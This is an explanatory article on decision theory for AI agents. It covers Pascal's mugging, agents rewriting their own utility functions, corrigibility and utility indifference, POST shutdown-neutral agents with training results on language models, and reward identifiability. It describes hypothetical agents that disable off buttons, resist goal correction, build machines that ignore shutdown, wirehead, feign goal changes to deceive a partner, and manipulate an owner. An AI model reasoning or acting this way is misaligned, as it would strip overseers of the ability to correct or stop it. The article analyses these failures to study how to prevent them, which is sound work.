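Square-root utility solves this version, because the expected utility is about 2.41, the same as that of 5.8 clips for certain. But if the prizes are 4, 16, 64 and so on, their square roots are 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the expected utility is infinite again. We can do the same for any utility function without an upper limit, because we can always find prizes whose utilities at least double at each step.

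*Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* summarises an argument by the economist Robert Aumann that utilities should be bounded. If they weren't, then for any chance of winning, however small, there would be some prize so good that the agent would give up a long and happy life for a gamble with that chance of the prize and a far worse outcome otherwise.

The paper's response is to give a long and happy life infinite utility, so that no finite prize can outweigh it. This violates Continuity, and an agent with these preferences would give up any finite prize to avoid the slightest reduction in its chance of such a life.

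### Pascal's mugging

The St Petersburg game requires someone who can pay out unlimited prizes, but a related problem, Pascal's mugging, requires only a promise to pay. It is named after Pascal's wager about belief in God.

Suppose the program has 100 clips, and a stranger promises to return 10²³ tomorrow if it hands them over today. The program assigns a probability of only 10⁻²⁰ to the stranger keeping this promise. The offer is still worth 1,000 expected clips, so a program whose utility is the number of clips it has hands over the 100. If the probability were 10⁻³⁰, the stranger could make the offer worth just as much by promising 10³³.

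The program could protect itself if its probability for each promise shrank at least as fast as the number of clips promised grew. But a very large number can have a very short description. For example, 10 to the power of 10¹⁰ takes only a few characters to write but has about ten billion digits. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe a world in which the stranger delivers that many clips, and the program halves a hypothesis's probability for each bit in its description, as AIXI roughly does. The probability is then about 10⁻³⁰¹, and multiplying by it removes only about 301 of the ten billion digits from the expected number of clips.

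De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considers an agent that chooses an input, which the environment turns into an output that determines the agent's utility. The agent gives a positive probability to every computable rule that fits what it has seen so far, and these probabilities can't shrink faster than some computable function allows. He proves that, for a computable utility function, the expected utility of an untried input converges to a finite value if and only if the utility function is bounded.

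The proof works as follows:

1. List all computer programs in order, and let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs outputs for the chosen input, ignoring programs that never finish.
2. B(n) is greater than any given computable function for infinitely many n. No program can calculate it.
3. Use these outputs to construct hypotheses about the environment that fit the agent's data and whose utility is at least B(n) in size.
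4. The probabilities of these hypotheses shrink no faster than a computable function, so for infinitely many of them, utility multiplied by probability is at least 1 in size.
5. A sum with infinitely many such terms can't settle on a finite value.

The problem arises even without a mugger, because the agent already gives some probability to every one of these hypotheses. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly, with a utility function over everything it ever observes. If a computable utility function has no upper limit, the expected utility of every strategy is either infinite or undefined. If it has no lower limit either, the expected utility is always undefined. The agent then cannot use expected utility to choose between making clips and throwing away its wire.

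He suggests four ways out. The agent could consider fewer hypotheses. Its utility could depend on something other than its observations, in which case his theorem doesn't apply and the answer depends on the function. It could also have a utility function that no computer can calculate. For example, if utility is the length of the shortest program that produces the observations, it is unbounded, but its expected value is finite because observations with high utility need long programs and are therefore improbable. He thinks the simplest way out is to bound the utility function.

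### What a bound cures and what it costs

Suppose the program's utility is n/(n + 100), where n is the number of clips. Utility is 0 with no clips and 0.5 with 100, and it approaches 1 without ever reaching it, so expected utility is always finite. The original St Petersburg game is now worth about as much as 6.6 clips for certain. The mugger fails too, because handing over 100 clips lowers the program's utility by 0.5, while a promise with a 10⁻²⁰ probability of being kept adds at most 10⁻²⁰ to expected utility, however many clips the mugger promises.

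A bound can also limit what the program will sacrifice for clips. Thorstad calls it "rapid swamping" when an agent values a goal so strongly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the harm of disempowering humanity. If clips can never be worth more than 1 and harming people lowers utility by 2, no number of clips justifies certain harm. But the program would still accept any chance of harm below about 25% to raise its utility from 0.5 to almost 1.

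But a bounded utility function doesn't necessarily make the program stop. With this one, the program always prefers another clip and will take any wire it can get without giving something up, though it is less willing to gamble on a small chance of making many more clips. If the function instead rises to 100 clips and then stays flat, the program no longer prefers more than 100, but the problem of recounts returns.

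The bound also has to be low enough. If utility is the number of clips up to a bound of 10³⁰, the mugger can still offer 10³⁰ clips, and at a probability of 10⁻²⁰ that offer is worth ten billion clips in expectation.

If the bound is low, the program becomes very cautious as its utility approaches it. With a million clips, its utility is about 0.9999, so it refuses any gamble with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing them all, whatever it could win. This may suit a paperclip workshop, but it is harder to accept if utility measures something like the number of lives saved. Someone who thinks that saving twice as many people is always twice as good can't express that view with a bounded function. To use one, they have to choose a point at which further lives begin to count for much less, and the mathematics of convergence doesn't determine where that point should be.

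### Gambles that happen only once

Some people object that expected utility is an average, and that an average gives little information about a gamble that happens only once. The program in the first example will end up with 70 clips, 100 or none, but never the expected 80. On this view, the utility function alone can't determine the choice.

Repetition does affect the number of clips. If the program faces the same choice 100 times and the gambles are independent, always gambling yields 8,000 clips on average, with less than a 1% chance of ending up with fewer than the 7,000 it could have had for certain. Even the square-root program would then gamble every time if it applied the square root to the final total, since its expected utility would be about 89.4, compared with 83.7 for always taking the certain option.

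However, von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms are about single lotteries, so the case for maximising expected utility doesn't rest on long-run averages. The square-root program's utility function already accounts for its reluctance to gamble on a single occasion. Someone might prefer 2 clips for certain to a lottery with a 1% chance of 1 clip, a 49% chance of 2 and a 50% chance of 3, even though the lottery has a higher average. That preference is consistent with maximising expected utility if going from 1 clip to 2 adds more than 50 times as much utility as going from 2 to 3.

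The objection is correct about goals that are stated only as a quantity. If the goal is to "make as many paperclips as possible", the program should prefer 100 clips to 70, but the goal doesn't determine whether it should give up a certain 70 for an 80% chance of 100. The owner has to decide that by choosing the shape of the utility function, though no shape can represent the preferences of an owner who would make both of Allais's choices.

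## What if the agent can change its goal or be switched off?

An agent that can rewrite its own utility function usually has a reason to keep it unchanged, as long as it foresees the effects of a rewrite and judges them by its current function. An agent that instead judges the future by whatever function it will have then does best to install one that is always at its maximum. The first kind of agent also has a reason to stop people from correcting its goal or switching it off. Designers can try to make the agent value shutdown exactly as much as continuing to run, but this leaves other problems unsolved. One recent proposal is to build agents that have no preference about how long they run.

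### Three ways to value a rewrite

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies agents whose every action has two parts. One part affects the world, like a move in chess. The other determines which strategy or utility function the agent will have at the next step, and the agent can keep its present one. If it installs a new utility function, it will then follow the best strategy for that function. Each step has a utility between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ gives later steps less weight.

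Their example is a program that plays chess through a text interface. After each move it receives a reward between 0 and 1, which depends on whether the move was legal and whether either side has just won. Its utility is the latest reward. The designer expects it to look for good moves, but the interface has a bug. The program can type a certain command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

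Whether the agent types the command depends on how it calculates the value Q of an action. Let h′ be the history after the action and the next observation. The agent's present utility function and strategy are u and π, and the action replaces them with u′ and π′. V is the value of everything after that step, calculated in the same way, and E is the average over possible observations.

- **Hedonistic:** Q = E[u′(h′) + γ · V(h′, π)]. The agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then.
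- **Ignorant:** Q = E[u(h′) + γ · V(h′, π)]. The agent scores every future step with its present function, and predicts that its present strategy will go on choosing its actions.
- **Realistic:** Q = E[u(h′) + γ · V(h′, π′)]. The agent scores every future step with its present function, but predicts that the strategy it installs will choose its actions.

If γ is 0.9, a utility of 1 at every step adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Suppose honest play earns an average reward of 0.5 a step, for a total of 5. After the rewrite, the program has no reason to play well, and its careless moves earn 0.1 a step, for a total of 1. Counting from the first step after the decision, the three kinds of program value their options as follows:

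| Program | Value of keeping the goal | Value of rewriting it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | **10** | Rewrites |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Either |
| Realistic | **5** | 1 | Keeps |

Everitt and colleagues prove a general theorem for each row. For a hedonistic agent, installing the utility function "always 1" at every step is an optimal strategy. Utility can't exceed 1 at any step, so no strategy can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), and this one reaches that maximum. The agent would make the same choice even if it foresaw its careless moves, because it would assign those a utility of 1 too.

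After the rewrite, the chess program only has to make sure that nobody restores the old function. In the worst case, its only aim is to survive and keep its perfect score, which could make it hard to stop. In milder cases, it is indifferent to being switched off. Everitt and colleagues leave open what determines which case occurs.

An ignorant agent gives the same value to any two strategies that differ only in the successor they install at some step. It predicts that its present strategy will choose all its later actions in either case, and neither its utility function nor its beliefs depend on the successor, so every term in the sum is the same. The agent has no incentive to change itself or to avoid changing itself by accident. A Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer has modified itself, and an ignorant rover would give that damage no weight.

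The theorem is that if a realistic agent's first strategy is optimal, every strategy it later installs will also choose optimal actions, as judged by the original utility function. Suppose the agent considers a successor that would choose badly after some possible observation. Because the agent gives every possible observation a positive probability, installing this successor has a lower expected value than keeping the present strategy, so the agent rejects the successor. The next strategy is therefore as good as the first, and the same argument applies to each one after that.

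Hibbard had shown that such an agent has at least one optimal strategy that never modifies itself. The newer theorem covers all of its optimal strategies, however they break ties. The theorem still allows harmless changes, such as making the code run faster without changing the moves it chooses. Designers don't need to add a penalty for self-modification, which would be hard to write without also ruling out useful changes.

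### The price of keeping a goal

Omohundro listed protecting one's utility function from change among the basic drives. Everitt and colleagues' results support this for realistic agents, but their theorem covers changes to the function, not to its input. A realistic chess program won't set its utility to "always 1", but it may still alter the chessboard software to report wins, much as Ring and Orseau's agents used the delusion box.

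The theorem also assumes that the agent knows exactly what each modification does, which a real program would have to learn. It covers only the situations that the agent reaches, so the agent may install a strategy that prescribes bad actions in situations that cannot arise.

A more serious problem is that the original function may be wrong. Suppose the workshop owner wrote a utility function that scores clips passing the counter, and now wants to replace it with one that scores usable clips. The program expects 100 counts a day if it keeps the present function and 60 if it is corrected, because it would then work more slowly. It judges the correction by the present function, so it would give up anything less than 40 counts a day to prevent it. Telling the program that the owner made a mistake doesn't help, because its utility function scores only counts, not what the owner meant to write.

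Everitt and colleagues mention two related problems. Some designers want an agent to refine its utility function as it learns more about what people want. If each update replaces the old function with a new one, a realistic agent will prefer to modify itself so that it no longer learns. Designers also make agents sometimes try unfamiliar actions, to keep the agents from getting stuck with a false picture of the world. These experiments usually lower expected utility, so a realistic agent may remove the part of itself that causes them.

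### When changing the goal pays

A realistic agent can have good reason to change its goal if doing so changes how others treat it. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an agent's promise to a player called Alice. In a workshop version, Alice could give the agent enough wire for 100 clips today in return for 20 of the clips tomorrow. Once the agent has the wire, it does better to keep all 100 clips. Alice foresees this and refuses, so the agent makes no clips.

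Suppose the program first adds a term to its utility function that makes breaking a promise as bad as losing 50 clips, and lets Alice inspect the code. Alice sees that it will now keep its promise, so she hands over the wire and the program ends up with 80 clips. The change is better by the program's old utility function, which ranks 80 clips above none.

Alice responds to the program's goal as well as to its behaviour, so the program can't just act as promised and leave its utility function alone. The better strategy under the old function has to include changing that function. Everitt and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the agent's observations never depend on how it has modified itself, so their theorem is compatible with the promise to Alice. Both the program and the agent in the theorem judge a change by the function they have before making it.

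According to Miller and colleagues, an agent should change its utility function if and only if it expects the change to lead to better results as judged by its current function. They think this will usually require that the agent cares how others treat it and that others can at least partly observe its function. An agent that quickly became far more powerful than everyone else would have little reason to change its function.

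Pretending to change would be even better if it worked. If Alice detects the pretence with probability c and then refuses to trade, pretending is worth 100(1 − c) clips, so a real change is better only if c is above 0.2. The program could also make a real change and hide a mechanism that restores its old function later. Alice has a reason to look for it. The changed program does too, because it no longer wants its old function back.

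Miller and colleagues apply the same reasoning to other kinds of bargaining. If two agents have to agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, an agent that would find any share below $80 terrible will probably get $80. But if both agents have given themselves this utility function, neither gets anything.

An agent can also end up worse off by making itself unable to lie. Suppose it has to defend a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker leaves a strong castle alone, destroys a weak one, and raids only the fields if it can't tell which it is facing. An agent that can't lie will say its castle is strong whenever this is true, so the attacker can infer from silence that the castle is weak. This agent therefore loses the castle half the time, while an agent that can lie always suffers a raid, because the attacker can't rely on what it says. If losing the castle lowers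 the agent's utility by d and a raid lowers it by r, being able to lie is better when r is less than d/2.

A series of changes can also end in disaster, judged by the agent's original utility function. In another of their examples, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser ally, and each adopts a utility function that weights clips and tacks equally. A powerful third agent that loves tacks and hates clips then threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Under the function the two allies share, the extra tacks they could make in peace outweigh the loss of every clip, so both agree. The former paperclip maximiser now wants to destroy paperclips, even though each change was an improvement according to the function it had at the time.

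The agent could have guarded against this by choosing a second utility function that ruled out any further change that was worse according to the first. But the thumbtack maximiser would then have had less reason to trust it, because an agent that still defers to its old goal has only partly given that goal up.

### Making shutdown neither better nor worse

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) uses shutdown, a simple form of correction, to study how an agent could accept correction without having a reason to resist. In the paper's model, the agent acts, observes whether its programmers have pressed an off button, and then acts again. One utility function, U_N, scores its normal work. Another, U_S, scores what happens if they press the button, and gives the highest score to shutting down.

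"Corrigibility" (Soares et al., 2015) sets five requirements for the combined utility function. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button. It should have no incentive to prevent a press, and none to cause one. Any agents or machines it builds should also obey the button. Until the button is pressed, the agent should maximise U_N, the utility function for its normal task.

Suppose the workshop program's task is worth 10 and the owner will press the button with probability 0.5. The program can disable the button or cause a press itself, and either costs 1. The best choice depends on the utility of shutdown:

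| Utility of shutdown | Leave the button alone | Disable it | Cause a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | **9** | −1 |
| 10 | **10** | 9 | 9 |
| 20 | 15 | 9 | **19** |

If being shut down has a utility of 0, the program disables the button to protect its task, but if it has a utility of 20, the program brings about its own shutdown. If it can't reach the button in the second case, it might deliberately cause harm so that the owner presses it. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein (2024) considers this danger less serious and defends building agents whose goal is to be shut down, arguing that an agent that escaped human control would switch itself off before it hurt anyone.

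The program leaves the button alone if the shutdown utility is 10, or any other value between 8 and 12. This range assumes that interfering with the button reduces the program's utility by 1. If interfering reduces it by k instead, the range runs from 10 − 2k to 10 + 2k, so it shrinks toward 10 as interference becomes easier. A very capable agent would probably lose little utility by interfering, so the designer would have to set the shutdown utility almost exactly at 10.

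Soares and colleagues argue that even with a large penalty for touching the button, the agent would still gain from keeping it unpressed. The agent would therefore have a reason to look for methods the penalty doesn't cover, such as talking the owner out of pressing the button. They compare the penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread, when the solution is to redesign the heating.

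A fixed value of 10 also stops working when the program's prospects change. If it finds better wire and its task becomes worth 30, leaving the button alone is worth 0.5 · 30 + 0.5 · 10 = 20, while disabling it is worth 29. The utility of shutdown therefore has to follow the value of the task. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed a way to do this for an AI that people want to be able to blow up if it turns against them. In Soares and colleagues' version, if the agent's first action is a, its utility is

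- U_N if nobody presses the button, and
- U_S + f(a) if someone does, where f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a].

The first term in f gives the agent the utility it would have expected from its work if no one had pressed the button. The second cancels out the utility it expects from U_S. Its expected utility is therefore the same whether or not someone presses the button, so the agent won't give up any utility just to make a press more or less likely.

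Once someone presses the button, f(a) is already fixed and the agent can affect only U_S, so it shuts down. Before the press, it behaves exactly like an ordinary agent that is certain nobody will press the button.

### What indifference fails to secure

An agent that acts as if nobody will ever press the button has no reason to keep the button working. Suppose the workshop program is writing software for new machines. Making them obey the button takes extra effort, which lowers the value of its task from 10 to 9. If they don't obey it, they will keep running after a shutdown, which has a value of −1,000 under U_S.

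| Machines | U_N if nobody presses | U_S if someone presses | f(a) | Total if someone presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the button | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Ignore the button | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | **10** |

The program builds machines that ignore the button, because f would rise by as much as they lowered its score under U_S. For the same reason, it would not use any resources to repair a broken button.

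The agent also gains from having the button pressed after bad luck. Soares and colleagues illustrate this with a coin toss that gives the agent 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If the agent only watches, its expected utility is 5. But it can also build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected value of U_N without a press is 10. The adjustment makes a press worth 10 as well, so building the arm has an expected utility of 10.

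The agent cares which events lead to a press, because it can use a press to cancel a bad result, but it still doesn't care how likely a press is. An agent that can't build an arm might commit itself to wrecking the workshop whenever a batch of clips goes wrong, so that the owner switches it off. If it expects the owner to press the button after a result it considers very good, it has a reason to change the owner's mind.

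Soares and colleagues suggest that the coin problem might be solved if the agent considered what would have happened if nobody had pressed the button, instead of only the cases in which nobody does. The problem of the disobedient machines seems harder to them, because it comes from the compensation that makes the agent indifferent. Armstrong's own version avoids that problem, but its agent acts as if it had false beliefs and accepts bad gambles.

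An agent ordered to preserve the button above all else might use most of its resources to keep checking that it could still shut down, just as the program with a target of 100 clips kept recounting its tray. Shutdown is also hard to define for an agent that is halfway through constructing a building. If its cranes stop immediately, people nearby may get hurt, but taking the building down safely might require parts of the agent to run for days.

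### No preference about how long to run

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) argues that the exact balance indifference requires is easily upset. If an agent is indifferent between a short history and a long one, making the long one slightly better gives it a reason to avoid shutdown. Soares and colleagues' results and Thornley's 2024 theorem both assume that the agent's preferences satisfy Completeness, so he proposes dropping that axiom.

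Thornley proposes training agents to satisfy Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is the agent's whole history up to shutdown. A POST agent has preferences between many trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

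Suppose the workshop program can make 10 clips in a one-day history, or either 30 or 1,000 clips in a two-day history. If it satisfies POST, it always chooses 1,000 clips over 30, since both take two days, but it chooses at random between the one-day history and either two-day history. No utility function can represent these choices, because the one-day history would need the same utility as each two-day history, while the two-day histories would need different utilities from each other.

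Thornley finds smaller gaps of this kind in ordinary life. Someone may choose at random between pistachio ice cream and mint, with or without chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chips over plain mint. Adding raisins to the mint would be enough to make him choose pistachio. A POST agent has no preference between histories of different lengths, however much either one is improved or worsened.

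He proves that POST and some further conditions imply a rule he calls Neutrality+. Roughly, the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. It acts as a person might if they were certain that they couldn't affect their chance of dying at any moment.

Suppose the program will make 10 clips if it runs for one day and 30 if it runs for two, with a 0.5 chance of each. Disabling the button would use one clip's worth of wire and raise the chance of a second day to 0.9.

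| | Clips in a one-day history | Clips in a two-day history | Expected clips overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | **10** | **30** | 20 |
| Disable it | 9 | 29 | **27** |

An ordinary clip maximiser uses the last column and disables the button. A POST agent compares histories of the same length, finds that it would make one fewer clip in each case if it disabled the button, and leaves the button alone. The two agents behave differently even though both care only about paperclips. Thornley considers this the main advantage of POST, because the designer doesn't have to give the agent the right values first. POST is also a simpler condition than a dislike of resisting shutdown. Satisfying the user and manipulating the user can both prevent early shutdown, but only manipulation counts as resistance, and that distinction depends on complicated human preferences.

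Giving up Completeness exposes the agent to a kind of money pump. The program might start with 1,000 clips in two days, swap them for 10 clips in one day, and then swap those for 30 clips in two days. It would choose each swap at random but end up with something it likes less than what it started with. One might expect a capable agent to complete its preferences to prevent this.

Thornley replies that the agent can make a plan that avoids such losses and stick to it. Some philosophers consider this irrational, because the agent's choice then depends on which offers it accepted or refused earlier. Thornley argues that it matters to a designer only that an agent can behave this way.

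*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a different model. In that model, a person signals preferences to a machine whose payoff depends on fulfilling them, and every act includes an instruction about shutdown. One requirement is that preferences about shutdown and preferences about other acts should not affect each other.

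POST is a narrower aim than the one Soares and colleagues set. Thornley focuses on shutdown and doesn't claim that POST makes an agent accept other changes to its goal or repair its safety devices.

### Training agents to be neutral

Ordinary training in a fully observable environment always has a best strategy without random choices, so it may not produce a POST agent. Thornley's method lowers the agent's reward when it repeatedly chooses histories of the same length, and keeps it from observing or remembering which lengths it chose before. Suppose there are two lengths and two rounds, and the agent chooses the short history with probability p each time. It chooses the same length twice with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is lowest when p is 1/2, so an agent that can't remember its first choice does best to choose at random.

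Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tried this on simple agents that collect coins on a grid. They measured two things. Usefulness is the number of coins an agent collects as a share of the most it could collect in a history of that length, averaged over the lengths it chooses. Neutrality is the entropy of the lengths:

Neutrality = −Σ P(length) · log₂ P(length)

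With two possible lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses each length half the time, about 0.47 if it chooses one 90% of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one. The agents learned to be both useful and neutral.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the experiments to new grids and to language models. On grids reserved for testing, agents trained with the new reward were 11% or 18% more useful than agents trained in the ordinary way, depending on the learning algorithm. They then gave the language models a new kind of problem, in which a model could give something up to influence when shutdown happened.

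| Model | Average probability of influencing shutdown, before → after | Prompts on which this was the likeliest choice, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.62 → 0.30 | 59% → 1% |
| Llama | 0.42 → 0.23 | 53% → 0% |

Cullen and colleagues call this early evidence that the method could work for more advanced agents. The training clearly carried over to a problem that the models hadn't practised. But an agent that fully satisfied Neutrality+ would never give anything up just to change when shutdown happens, and these models still did so with a probability of 0.30 or 0.23.

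Neutrality can also make an agent less productive. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) gives the example of a game on a grid that lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button that delays shutdown. Suppose the agent can collect one coin in the short game and two in the long one. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects two. A neutral agent presses it half the time and collects 1.5 on average. It still gets a perfect score for usefulness, because it collects all the coins it can in each length of game. If the long game offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would still press the button only half the time and average 50.5.

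Thorstad compares this agent to someone who reasons that he shouldn't pay his taxes, because he will be better off with the money whether or not he goes to jail for tax evasion. Both ignore how their choice affects which case they end up in. Thorstad says that Cullen and colleagues recognise that their measure differs from everyday usefulness. The agent misses out on coins because of the same property that is supposed to make it safe. If it pressed the button to collect more coins, it would also have a reason to delay its own shutdown.

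Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely agents are to resist a shutdown that matters. Thorstad argues that Thornley's 2024 theorem doesn't establish how likely that is. The theorem assumes that the agent cares only about the results, not about whether it has interfered with the button. Thorstad's dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when asked. Similarly, an agent that cares about people's wishes may prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop. The request may also convince it that carrying on would be dangerous.

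Thornley's case for POST doesn't depend on such agents being impossible. He expects designers to first train agents to do what people want and to dislike resisting shutdown, and offers POST as a third line of defence in case both attempts fail.

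## How many utility functions fit the same instruction?

Infinitely many utility functions can fit the same instruction, and watching an agent's behavior rarely narrows them down to one. An observer can learn about an agent's utility function from its choices only by assuming something about how rational the agent is and what it could value. Trained systems raise a similar problem, because several goals can fit everything that happened during training.

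### What "make paperclips" leaves open

A goal is underspecified if several different utility functions fit it equally well. The instruction "make paperclips" leaves at least five questions open:

- What counts as a paperclip, and does it have to hold paper?
- When do the clips have to exist?
- Whose clips count, only the program's or also the neighbour's?
- How much wire, electricity and damage is one more clip worth?
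- How large a risk of ending up with no clips is acceptable for the chance of making more?

Even if each of the five questions had only three possible answers, the answers would combine into 3⁵ = 243 utility functions. Most of the questions have far more answers, since any date could be the deadline and any number could be the price of a clip.

Suppose the workshop owner asks two programmers to turn "make paperclips" into a utility function. One counts all clips ever made and the other counts the clips in stock on Friday. Both functions fit his instruction, so it was underspecified. An objective is misspecified if it is definite but ranks outcomes differently from how its author intended. If the owner asks both programmers to score the number on the chute counter, they write the same function. But if he wants usable clips, that function is misspecified, because a scrap of wire that passes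 the counter scores as much as a good clip.

An underspecified instruction can easily become a misspecified objective. A program can only maximise a definite function, so someone has to answer the questions the instruction leaves open, and may answer them carelessly or without noticing. But some of these questions may make no difference. If the program starts on Monday with an empty tray and no clip leaves the workshop before Friday, the two programmers' functions always give the same number.

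### Learning a utility function from choices

An observer can try to answer the open questions by watching what the agent chooses. Suppose the program takes 70 clips for certain and refuses a gamble that yields 100 clips with probability 0.6 and none otherwise. All three utility functions below fit this choice, but they lead to different choices if the gamble is more likely to succeed.

| Utility of n clips | Choice at probability 0.6 | At 0.8 | At 0.9 |
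|---|---|---|---|
| n | Sure thing | Gamble | Gamble |
| √n | Sure thing | Sure thing | Gamble |
| 1 if n is at least 60, otherwise 0 | Sure thing | Sure thing | Sure thing |

Two more choices are therefore enough to tell these three functions apart, but many others remain. Suppose that having zero clips has a utility of 0. If the program refuses the gamble at 0.8 and accepts it at 0.9, the utility of 70 clips is between 80% and 90% of the utility of 100. The observer still knows nothing about the utility of 50 clips.

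More choices of this kind would narrow the range further. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, an agent's preferences over all possible lotteries determine its utility function up to a positive affine transformation. But the observer also has to know which features of the prizes matter to the agent. If every clip in these lotteries also passes the counter, the observer can't tell from the choices whether the program values clips or counts.

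### Rewards that favour the same strategy

Observers more often see an agent act over many steps than choose between lotteries. If the agent receives a reward at each step and maximises the discounted total, many different reward functions fit even a complete record of its best strategy. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes a large family of changes to the rewards that never affect which strategy is best.

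To make such a change, give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, add this bonus to its reward:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, and the later brackets cancel in the same way. After n steps, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) is left. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as n grows, so the bonuses change the total by −Φ(s₀). The agent can't affect its starting state, so every strategy's total changes by the same amount and the strategies keep the same ranking.

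Designers use bonuses to speed up learning, but bonuses without this form can change the best strategy. Klassen (2016) describes a 1998 experiment in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides about the paper. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a bicycle-riding agent for heading towards its goal but didn't penalise it for heading away, and the agent rode in circles around its starting point.

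In Klassen's simplified version, the bicycle moves along a row of places. Each move earns −1, except the last one, into the goal, which earns 100. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each forward move before the last, a move forward and a move back together earn 2 − 1 = 1, so without discounting the agent does best to go back and forth forever. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each backward move, the same two moves earn −2, as they did without the bonus, and the agent heads for the goal.

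*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that any other change to the rewards, except multiplying them all by a positive number, may alter the best strategy unless the designer knows more about the environment.

The result means that an observer can't detect some differences in reward from an agent's best strategy. Suppose one workshop program earns 1 for each clip. Another also earns a bonus for picking up wire and loses it, adjusted for discounting, when it uses the wire. Both have the same best strategies in every workshop, even though the second seems to value wire for its own sake. The bonuses can still affect how a program learns. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that they have the same effect on learning as giving the program different initial estimates of how good each action is.

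### What unlimited evidence leaves open

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out what an observer could learn about a reward function from each of several kinds of evidence, given an unlimited amount of it. The table gives four of their results.

| Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
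| Actions with random slips, which are rarer the more they cost | Potential-based bonuses, and moving reward between the possible results of an action if the average stays the same |
| Preferences between lotteries over whole histories | The unit of reward, potential-based bonuses that have the same potential in every starting state, and rewards for steps the agent can never reach |
| Comparisons between parts of histories, with random slips that are rarer the larger the difference | Only the rewards for impossible steps |

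A person who sometimes makes mistakes can reveal more than one who never does. If someone always picks the better of two histories, an observer learns their order but not how far apart they are. In the model of mistakes that Skalse and colleagues use, the probability of picking the better history rises with the difference in total reward. On one setting of the model, picking it 73% of the time implies a difference of 1, and picking it 88% of the time implies a difference of 2. An observer can infer these differences only if people make mistakes in the way the model assumes.

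The remaining uncertainty is often harmless. If the observer only wants to find a best strategy for the same environment, most kinds of evidence are enough, because every reward function that still fits has the same best strategies. Error-free comparisons are an exception when results depend on chance, because they give only the order of outcomes, and ranking lotteries also requires the distances between them.

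The uncertainty matters much more when the environment changes. Suppose the old press produces a clip half the time and jams half the time, and the program can use a hand tool with a certain reward of 4 instead. Consider two reward functions for the press:

| Reward function | Press works half the time | Press works 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 for a clip, 0 for a jam | 5 on average, so use the press | 9 on average, so use the press |
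| 0 for a clip, 10 for a jam | 5 on average, so use the press | 1 on average, so use the hand tool |

As long as the press works half the time, an observer who knows the program's strategy, and even the exact expected value of every action, can't tell which of these functions it has. Once the press is repaired, the functions favour different tools. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if a new environment changes the probabilities of an action's results, then for any expected reward we choose, some reward function fits all the old evidence and gives the action that expected reward in the new environment. This requires rewards that can vary with an action's result, as they do here.

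The observer in the workshop could solve the problem by finding out whether the program prefers a clip to a jam, or by watching it use several presses that jam at different rates. Skalse and colleagues suggest combining evidence from several environments for the same reason. However, they assume that the observer already knows how the agent turns its rewards into actions, and they note that people rarely fit the usual models exactly.

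### Telling preferences from mistakes

The problem is much worse without that knowledge. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward function paired with a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer has to work out both parts from the behaviour alone.

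Suppose the workshop owner plays cards every Friday and usually loses money. Each of these pairs fits every card he has ever played:

| How he plans | What he wants |
|---|---|
| Sensibly, with ordinary human mistakes | To win money |
| The exact reverse of the planner above | To lose money |
| Perfectly | To play exactly the cards he plays |
| He plays the same cards whatever he wants | Nothing |
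| He always picks the worst action for his goal | To avoid playing the cards he plays |

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. The proof takes one step, because a planner can produce the behaviour whatever the reward function is. Watching the owner play other games doesn't narrow down the reward function, since a planner can produce the owner's behaviour in those too.

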